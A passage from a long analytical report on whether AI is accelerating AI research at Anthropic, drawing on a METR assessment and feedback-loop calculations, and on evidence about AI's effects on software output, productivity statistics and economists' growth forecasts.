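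1. **The return to research.** This is the r of the earlier sections. Algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year, and so did research staff and experimental compute, so they set the return at 1.
2. **The effect of better AI on research effort.** This is the percentage gain in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on it.
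3. **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** Across many models, a doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 ECI points. If better algorithms work like extra compute, each 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

The unknown second quantity must therefore exceed 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 15 percent per point. At that value, a model that is one point better raises research effort by 15 percent, which eventually makes algorithms about 15 percent more efficient. That adds roughly one more point, so the cycle barely sustains itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive to reach that threshold.

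To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. The two models are 16 points apart. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start and use the fourfold gain from the Mythos Preview survey for the end. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, below the threshold.

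Both numbers could easily be wrong by enough to reverse the result. The table shows how the threshold changes with the assumed growth of efficiency and research effort.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Threshold if research effort triples each year | Threshold if it grows fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 15% | 23% |
| 3.5-fold a year | 13% | 20% |
| 10-fold a year | 7% | 11% |

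The higher of the two estimates given earlier for all stages of training is tenfold. Using it lowers the threshold to 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase in AI coding suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold.

The 9 percent is also an average over 16 points. If the entire fourfold gain came in the last eight, the recent value would be 19 percent per point. But a fourfold gain in people's output raises research effort by less than fourfold, because research also depends on experiments, which need compute. If labour and compute count equally, research effort has only doubled, and the average over all 16 points is about 4 percent per point.

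The conclusion that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself is uncertain, because different but reasonable inputs put AI research on either side of the threshold. There is better evidence that the loop is getting stronger, since nearly every measure of AI's usefulness to researchers has risen. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Inside Anthropic

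METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines the speed of progress directly. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary. Anthropic provided data on each stage of training and the computing power it used, test scores for internal models, its own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for future models. METR also interviewed staff.

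The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than this interval. Most of the staff on the project think that as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and the team disagreed substantially.

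The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the models METR considered, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4, were unreleased. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

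METR attributes most of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress as of October to AI, and thinks AI's contribution has grown over time. Other causes probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. So far, AI has mostly helped people do research rather than doing it autonomously, but METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

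METR also looked for the bottlenecks that the gradual models predict. It found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would significantly hold back further progress over the next 12 months. This is the most important finding for the dispute over compute, because it comes from people who saw how one company runs its experiments. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.

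The result surprised many people who follow the question closely. METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely because, with diminishing returns and progress dependent on compute, other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast. In METR's 2025 forecasting study, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. A doubling is a smaller change, but it has come three years before that date.

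### What Anthropic had said before

The assessment replaces several lower estimates from Anthropic itself. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) cites the company's August risk report as saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

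The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's assessment. He also cites an estimate of 1.7 times from the system card for a Haiku model.

In the week of METR's assessment, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's work on AI research must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold.

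### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what kind of evidence was missing. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

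The redactions make some of METR's conclusions harder to check than others. METR published its estimate from the benchmark scores with a confidence interval, and outsiders can partly compare it with the scores of released models. They can't check why METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, because Anthropic removed that evidence, along with much of the analysis of bottlenecks. These two findings matter most for judging whether the acceleration will continue.

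Anthropic also had reason to welcome a finding of fast progress, since it was about to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although the companies give it access to their models. This independence makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely, but METR had to work with data that Anthropic chose to provide.

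### Reasons to doubt the doubling

METR lists several ways it may have overestimated the acceleration. The AECI mostly measures performance on tasks that a computer can score automatically, so the doubling may reflect only the narrow acceleration described earlier, with little change in messier work.

The comparison may also overstate the acceleration because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If a more typical rate for those years was 30 percent higher, the acceleration would be about 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

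Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the usual pace before and after. He thinks the newest internal models rule this out, because including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. That increase is well within METR's confidence interval, so it is weak evidence against a single jump.

Including unreleased models can also distort the trend if old and new models are dated differently. Suppose an analyst dates older models by their release and the newest ones by the end of training, which normally comes three months before release. Even if the pace of progress hadn't changed, the last year would seem to contain 15 months of progress, a speed-up of 25 percent. This kind of error could explain part of the acceleration but not all of it.

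AI's help may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues mention the common observation that when agents optimise an algorithm on their own, their gains quickly shrink. Some of the past year's progress may have come from a backlog of easy improvements that researchers hadn't had time to try. If so, progress would slow again once AI had worked through the backlog, even if the agents were as good as before.

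METR's estimate may also be too low, because some of the growth rates it examined had risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice. Overall, some acceleration at Anthropic seems very likely, but a full doubling that extends beyond tasks that are easy to grade is much less certain. METR did not study any other company.

### What a doubling requires

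Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two.

First, progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so their product grows 12-fold. An index like the ECI rises by a fixed amount each time this product doubles, so for the index to rise twice as fast, the product has to grow 12 × 12, or 144-fold, a year. If compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to grow 36-fold, which means doubling a little over three times as often as before. Cotra estimates a speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because its size and cause are uncertain.

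Second, researchers need experiments as well as ideas. If labour and experimental compute contribute equally to progress, labour must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or about four to nine times. Third, faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Several months into the acceleration, labour would therefore have to increase even more to keep up the same pace, and Cotra guesses it would need to be about ten times as large.

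She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. The match is only weak support, because the true figure could, as she admits, be much higher or lower, and METR's own trial showed that people judge such gains badly. In her second step, she also assumes a σ of one between labour and compute. If σ were 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort with the same experiments, so labour alone could not have tripled the pace of algorithmic progress. Either labour and compute are easier to substitute for each other than that, or AI has also made the experiments more productive.

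If the self-reports were accurate, they would also give some indication of how strong the feedback is. At the threshold of 15 percent per point, productivity doubles about every 4.5 points. Staff reported twice the benefit from the best internal model as from Mythos 5. If the two models are fewer than 4.5 points apart, the recent increase is above the threshold, provided that all of it counts as extra research effort. If labour is only half of research effort, the gap would have to be below about 2.2 points.

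### One jump or a growing loop

A doubling in the pace of AI progress looks the same at first whether it comes from a one-time jump in research effort, the start of self-sustaining acceleration, or a feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself but is boosted by growing computing power.

The table compares these possibilities using the same growth rates as before. It assumes that research effort would triple every year without AI, that the return to research is 1, that nobody duplicates work and that every improvement immediately helps with the next. All three cases start when progress on the index reaches twice its old pace.

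| How AI's help to researchers develops | Pace at the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays fixed | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| It grows by 9% per ECI point | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| It grows by 15% per ECI point | 2.0 | 5.6 | 18 |

When AI's help stays fixed, harder problems soon cancel most of the benefit. The benefit fades more slowly if researchers duplicate much of each other's work, but it still fades. A single jump in October 2025 therefore fits METR's findings poorly. To average 1.9 times the old pace over a year, a single jump would have had to raise research effort more than tenfold at once, and the pace would have dropped to about 1.2 times the old pace by now. A series of smaller jumps, one with each new model, fits better.

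If the feedback is 9 percent per point, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, it is below the threshold, but growing staff and computing power keep the pace at slightly more than double. METR's main result is what one would expect in this case, so a lasting doubling would not prove that AI research had crossed the threshold.

In the last row, AI's help grows at the threshold rate, and growing inputs make the pace explode. The calculation exaggerates the speed because companies need months to train each new model, but it shows why Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

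The next readings of the AECI should rule out some of these cases. If the pace is five times the old rate by spring 2027, even a noisy index will show it. Telling 1.3 times the old rate from 2.2 times will take longer, because even with a full year of data, METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders would also need to know how fast Anthropic's training and experimental compute grew over the same period, since a rising pace might only reflect more chips.

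Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct test, a randomised trial to measure how much more productive researchers become with more capable models. For instance, Anthropic could give some research teams Model 2 and others Model 4, then compare how much they improve a training process in the same time with the same number of chips. Dividing the difference in improvement by the gap between the models in index points would give the number missing from the calibration. Few people would have a reason to refuse, as many did in METR's second trial, because every team would have AI.

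## Whether better AI is raising output and productivity

A speed-up inside Anthropic raises national output only once other people use the better models in their jobs, get more done with them, and turn the extra work into something customers want. As of late 2026, people who write software get much more done with AI, but the gains in finished products are smaller, and the gains are too small to see in statistics for the whole economy.

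### How much work involves AI

Worker surveys show that AI use is growing fast from a low base. According to a tracker by Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and colleagues, cited in an early 2026 overview in Mint, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it every day, and the share of all working hours that involved AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to just 5.7 percent in mid-2025.

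These shares allow a rough estimate of the effect on productivity. A review of studies in real workplaces, also cited by Mint, finds that people get 15 to 30 percent more done with AI on average. If an extra 1.6 percent of all hours become that much more productive, productivity across the economy rises by 0.24 to 0.48 percent. Mint's estimate is 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points over a year, which it considers too generous because workers may not use all the time they save productively.

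Both inputs are dated. The survey of hours was done before most people had access to AI agents, and some of the best-known experiments tested the chatbots of 2023. Better models could raise productivity even without new users. If AI doubled what people produce in the 5.7 percent of hours that involve it, instead of raising it by 30 percent, the economy would gain another 4 percent. But to lift annual growth from 2 to 10 percent, AI would have to double productivity in a further 8 percent of all working hours every year.

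*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper with most of its analysis from June 2026, finds that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms use it little or not at all. In a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and others, which Mint cites, nine out of ten senior managers had seen no measurable improvement in labour productivity by early 2026.

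The revenue of AI companies is more impressive. Carollo and colleagues report that companies which produce AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output. But revenue measures what customers spend on AI, which can grow much faster than their output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that one software company's spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while the number of code changes per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. The spending may still have been worthwhile. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, the tool pays for itself once it makes that developer about 6 percent more productive.

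### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the same company's chief technology officer told his engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it becomes part of the product. He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using company records of who used AI and when.

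The company reached its target in the tenth month, but it is much less clear how much of the increase came from AI.

| Comparison | Pull requests per developer, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025, unadjusted | 2.09 |
| Developers against their own past, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72 |
| The same, minus monthly changes common to all developers | 1.46 |
| Average since adoption, against developers who had not yet adopted | 1.14 to 1.18 |

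He and colleagues use 1.46 as their main estimate. The lowest estimates are not clearly different from no effect, but they think these understate a gain that grows over time. The estimates vary widely because most developers increased their use of AI in the same months, which leaves few people to compare them with. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the keenest adopters may also have changed how they worked in other ways.

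The same difficulty makes it impossible to say whether better models caused the gain. Developers submitted about 1.5 times as many pull requests after three months with AI and twice as many after nine, but they could have been learning to use it, or the models could have improved in the meantime. When He and colleagues tested for jumps after new models came out, they included a fake release date in August 2025, which seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

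They found little sign that developers were gaming the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines instead of shrinking, and longer working time explains at most a fifth of the gain. But none of their checks measures the extra code's value to customers.

The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and the company coped mostly by using AI to review code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which is reassuring, but a badly designed program can work for years before its design causes problems.

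He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, because it puts no limit on AI spending. Adoption there raised output by 44 percent in code projects started since 2022. In older projects the gain was only 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. A bank that runs on decades-old systems might therefore benefit much less.

### From code to finished software

More code changes help the economy only if they lead to better or cheaper software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the gains from code changes to finished programs, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines; agents that work alongside a developer; and agents that work on their own. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all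 three.

| Measure of output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

The analysis compares each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. This avoids comparing AI users with people who secretly use AI too, but anything else that changed during the year could look like an effect of AI. The study by He and colleagues instead removed all changes common to a given month, which may partly explain why its estimate for pull requests is so much lower.

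Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links, since people still have to review and release what AI writes. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, σ, between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. With σ at 0.25, the free-task formula gives an output gain of only 26 percent when half of all work is done for free.

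But Demirer and colleagues infer σ from how the gains shrink, so other causes of the shrinkage could make σ look lower than it is. For example, when code is easier to produce, developers may be encouraged to try ideas they never intend to release. Their estimate is also for teams that had only recently adopted the tools. The company that He and colleagues studied replaced much of its human review within a year, so σ may be higher once firms have had time to reorganise.

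The evidence from users is weaker still. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. A growing share of new apps attracts hardly any users. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. Total use would also be slow to respond to better apps, because people have limited time to spend on their phones. The study leaves out the software that firms buy or build for their own use, where much of the benefit might be.

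These gains would be hard to find in national statistics even if they were all real. Software makes up about 2 percent of US output, so a 30 percent increase in software output would add about 0.6 percent to the total, spread over several years.

### Productivity in the national statistics

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). The Bureau will probably revise the quarterly figure upwards, because its first estimate came out before the government raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent (finanzen.at, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*,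 2026). An extra percentage point in one quarter's annual rate adds only a quarter of a point to growth over the year.

Productivity growth of about 2 percent a year is ordinary. It has averaged 2.2 percent since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* ("Wage-related inflation pressure is easing in the US") gives the Bureau's revised figures as 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025, so growth slowed while the use of AI spread.

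Output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment. Huiyu Li of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco separates this effect from total factor productivity. The table uses her figures from *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026).

| Period | Growth of output per hour, % a year | Growth of total factor productivity, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
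| 2005–2022 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Output per hour has grown one percentage point faster since 2023 than in the previous period, but only 0.2 points of this came from total factor productivity. Better technology contributed far more during the computer boom of the 1990s.

The most recent readings are lower. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* adjusts for utilization, or how hard people and machines work. A factory that adds a night shift produces more with the same machines, though its technology hasn't changed. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, productivity grew by 1.1 percent before this adjustment but fell by 0.42 percent after it.

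Technology is very unlikely to have got worse, so the fall probably reflects measurement error as well as a lack of visible gains. The quarterly figures swung from growth of 2.35 percent to a decline of 2.19 percent, at annual rates, within the year. They also date from August, before the Bureau's upward revisions. A gain of half a percentage point from AI could easily go unnoticed in data like these.

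Some economists think the data show AI already raising productivity. After US productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the consultancy Capital Economics argued that the AI boom was bringing lasting benefits well beyond investment in data centres. It pointed out that productivity was growing faster than in other developed countries and faster than before the pandemic. But output per hour hardly grew in the first quarter of 2026. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

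Slower growth in the labour supply is a simpler explanation than AI for output growing with almost no extra workers. Retirements and tighter immigration policy mean that the US economy now needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population, compared with over 150,000 in 2024, according to The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026). If AI were replacing workers in large numbers, unemployment should be rising, but it fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent in the year to November 2026. Mint adds that average productivity rises when low-productivity sectors such as farming and construction lose workers.

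The extra growth is also not concentrated in the industries that use AI most. In US Census Bureau surveys, adoption is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Li compared each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 with its contribution before the pandemic. Of these four, only professional services contributed more than before.

It may be too early to tell whether better AI is raising productivity. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the odds that the United States has entered a period of high productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the odds are 57 percent judging by output per hour and 21 percent judging by total factor productivity. With data only up to 1997, the model's results were similarly inconclusive, although the computer boom had already begun.

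### How much of the growth is data centres

Building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone finds a good use for the AI that runs in them. According to Mint, the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. This figure doesn't subtract imports, and many of the chips come from abroad, so the true share must be lower, perhaps much lower. For example, if a company spends $100 billion on a data centre and $60 billion of that goes on imported equipment, US output rises by only $40 billion.

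Li attributes 1.3 points of the 2.5 percent annual productivity growth since 2023 to more capital and heavier use of it, nearly twice as much as before. These two factors explain more of the recent improvement than efficiency does. She doesn't separate data centres from other investment, so their share is unknown.

The split between capital and efficiency may also make AI look worse than it is. These calculations normally assume that new equipment earns a typical return immediately. If chips sit idle until they have power connections, or until customers need them next year, measured total factor productivity is low now and rises later.

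### Gains the statistics could miss

Moll and Imas warn that GDP may not fully capture what AI does for people's welfare. In the simplest case, a chatbot answers a legal question for free, and a customer no longer pays a lawyer $300. GDP falls by $300 even though the customer is better off. It rises again only if the customer spends the money elsewhere and someone produces more to meet that demand.

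Changes in quality are even harder to measure. If a $20 subscription gives access to a much better model than it did last year, statisticians should treat this as a fall in price, but they have no agreed way to calculate how much better the model is. They also miss most of the spending on reorganisation that causes the productivity J-curve.

These errors distort measured growth only when the share of output missed changes. If statisticians always missed a tenth of output, measured growth would still be correct. The missed share would have to keep rising to hide fast growth, for example if true growth were 10 percent a year and official growth were 2 percent.

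| Years | True output (start = 100) | Official output | Share of true output missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 102 | 7% |
| 3 | 133 | 106 | 20% |
| 5 | 161 | 110 | 31% |
| 10 | 259 | 122 | 53% |

In a $30 trillion economy, the unmeasured output would be worth about $7,000 per American after one year and $45,000 after five. Free chatbots might conceivably be worth $7,000 a year to some people, but $45,000 for everyone would have to include houses, medical care, transport and other purchases, which would show up in wages, profits and tax receipts. Double-digit growth could therefore go unmeasured for a year or two at most, although a few tenths of a point could be missed for a decade.

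### Which limits fit the evidence

The national figures are equally consistent with slow adoption and weak links. If AI is involved in about 6 percent of working hours, its effect on the economy will be small whether firms have yet to adopt it or have adopted it but are held back by the tasks humans still do.

The software studies come closer to separating the weak-link and slow-adoption explanations, because they look at people who already use AI. Weak links can explain why developers who write 17 times as much code release only 1.3 times as many finished versions. Slow adoption could also explain this gap, if these teams still review and release software much as they did before AI and will catch up once they reorganise. The company that doubled its pull requests offers some support for this, since its gains grew with every few months of use and machines took over most of the reviewing.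 For now, the two explanations fit the software evidence about equally well too. They may even describe the same thing, if weak links are often tasks that could be automated but haven't been yet.

The largest measured gains are in programming, where a computer can check much of the work. One would expect this if AI's narrow capabilities are more advanced than its broad ones. If so, firms in other industries may use AI little because it isn't yet good enough at their work, and adopting it faster would not help them much.

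Diminishing returns in AI research explain the pattern least well. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, over roughly the same period in which US productivity growth slowed slightly. Slower model improvement is therefore probably not what is holding back output in 2026.

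## What each model predicts and how to tell them apart

Several models can explain the ordinary growth of 2026, but their predictions for later years differ. The table shows what each model predicts in its pure form. The growth figures are based on the simulations and forecasts described earlier. "Income shares" means how national income is divided between workers and the owners of capital.

| Position | AI progress once AI does AI research | GDP growth over ten years | Order of change | Income shares | Reading that would refute it |
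|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden explosion | Years of progress in months, even with a fixed stock of chips | About 2% a year until the jump, then 30% or more | AI research, then most other work almost at once | Stable, then labour's share collapses | AI does all the research, chips stay fixed, and progress keeps slowing |
| Weak links | Possibly very fast | 2–3% a year on past trends, about 10% if all machines improve like computers | Easily automated tasks, while the rest become more expensive | Income moves to whoever does the remaining tasks | Growth above 10% while AI does less than a third of today's human work |
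| Diminishing returns | A jump, then a slowdown unless chips or staff keep growing | No forecast of its own | Fields where AI is already good | Depends on how good AI gets | Progress keeps accelerating with fixed chips and staff |
| Slow adoption | Possibly very fast | Up to 4–5% a year | Software and new firms first, hospitals and power grids last | Labour's share falls slowly | Large, regulated industries reorganise within two or three years |
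| Gradual takeoff | Fast, in step with investment in chips | Climbs through 5, 10 and 20% | Office work, then physical work | Labour's share falls for years before growth peaks | AI can do almost all work while GDP growth is still normal |

The diminishing returns argument has no growth forecast because it is about how good AI gets, not how people use it. Several positions can be right at once. For example, AI capability could explode inside a few companies while slow adoption keeps GDP growth at 4 percent, so evidence for one row is not always evidence against another.

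### From growth rates to doubling times

At a constant annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1+g) years, which is about 16 years at 4.5 percent and 5 years at 15 percent.

| Growth a year | Output doubles in | Output after ten years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 122 |
| 4.5% | 16 years | 155 |
| 15% | 5 years | 405 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |

Moll and Imas collect predictions from AI insiders, most of which belong in the lower half of this table. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30 percent or more. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to reckon with "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100 percent a year. But an economy that grows by 15 percent a year also doubles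 twice in a decade, so his remark may be less extreme than they suggest.

### What 560 people expect

The most detailed evidence on what economists and others expect comes from a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, analysed answers from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Each forecast US growth overall and under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

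- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robotic taxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid.** AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

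An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. The scenarios don't cover how widely firms use AI.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13 percent chance, and the public gave it 18 percent. The table shows each group's median growth forecast in percent a year, with policy researchers and people from AI companies combined as AI experts.

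| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

According to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, slow AI progress would leave economic growth about the same, and moderate progress would add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points over the next five years. Under rapid progress, both AI experts and the public expect growth of more than 4 percent by the late 2040s.

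If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect the economy in 2050 to be 25 percent larger than in their overall forecast. They also expect 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 62 percent in early 2026. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that decline to AI. To explain why such capable AI would raise growth so little, economists most often cited slow adoption, as happened with electricity, cars and personal computers. Others pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

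The survey is better evidence of what most economists believe than of how likely an explosion is. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3 percent completed it. Participants saw historical data before they answered, which may have drawn their forecasts towards past values. The analysis of the full range of forecasts caps growth at 10 percent a year, although some experts predicted well above that. The last responses arrived nine months before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

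### A disagreement about AI or about the economy

Forecasters who expect different growth rates may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how much very capable AI would raise growth. The 14 forecasts collected in Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, suggest that they disagree about capability. In twelve of them, AI adds less than three percentage points to annual growth. The exceptions are Epoch AI's GATE model, at 30 points, and a 2024 paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, at 18. Both assume that AI eventually does all work. In Korinek and Suh's main scenario, this takes 20 years, and wages fall by about 85 percent once automation is far enough along.

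The low forecasts are not fully independent, because several draw on Acemoglu's work. Studies of Europe by the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank both use his method. The IMF study and one by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, both adopt his assumption that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of the tasks AI could do. If 23 percent is too low, the estimates that use it are too low as well.

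Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Cunningham. Their respondents disagreed widely even when told to assume the same AI progress. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), only 5.2 percent of the variance was between scenarios, and the rest was within them. For example, if AI progress is rapid, the middle 80 percent of economists' combined forecast for growth in 2025–29 runs from 1.2 to 6.4 percent a year, while the median differs from that of the overall forecast by only 0.8 points.

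The 5.2 percent probably understates how much AI matters. Some of the variation within a scenario comes from views on ageing or trade, which have nothing to do with AI. The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030, while the longer forecasts are for the late 2040s, so two people who agree about AI in 2030 but not in 2045 would seem to disagree only about economics.

Both findings can be right because they describe different things. In a published model, the author decides how much work AI takes over, and that choice determines most of the growth. Survey respondents who receive the same description of AI still have to judge how fast firms will adopt it and which tasks will hold it back. The Asterisk article adds that economists and technologists may start from different beliefs about how much growth is possible.

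Moll and Imas expect an explosion of capabilities, as the AI insiders do, but the two sides disagree about the economy. Business leaders expect only small effects in the near term. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who on average thought AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over three years.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus searched economic data for signs of explosive growth. His paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated from 2015 and appeared in a journal as Nordhaus (2021). He defines a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year.

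In Nordhaus's model, the number of workers is constant and technology makes capital 10 percent more effective each year. The elasticity of substitution between labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, is 1.25. Because this elasticity is above one, information capital makes up more and more of the economy, and growth takes off after about 70 years. The rate of innovation never changes, as Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes, so this explosion doesn't need AI to do research.

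If the economy were on this path, several statistics should already be moving in a particular direction. The table gives the working-paper results, which use data up to about 2015, and more recent evidence.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result then | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above one | Unclear: close to one | The studies Jones and Tonetti rely on give 0.3 to 0.7 |
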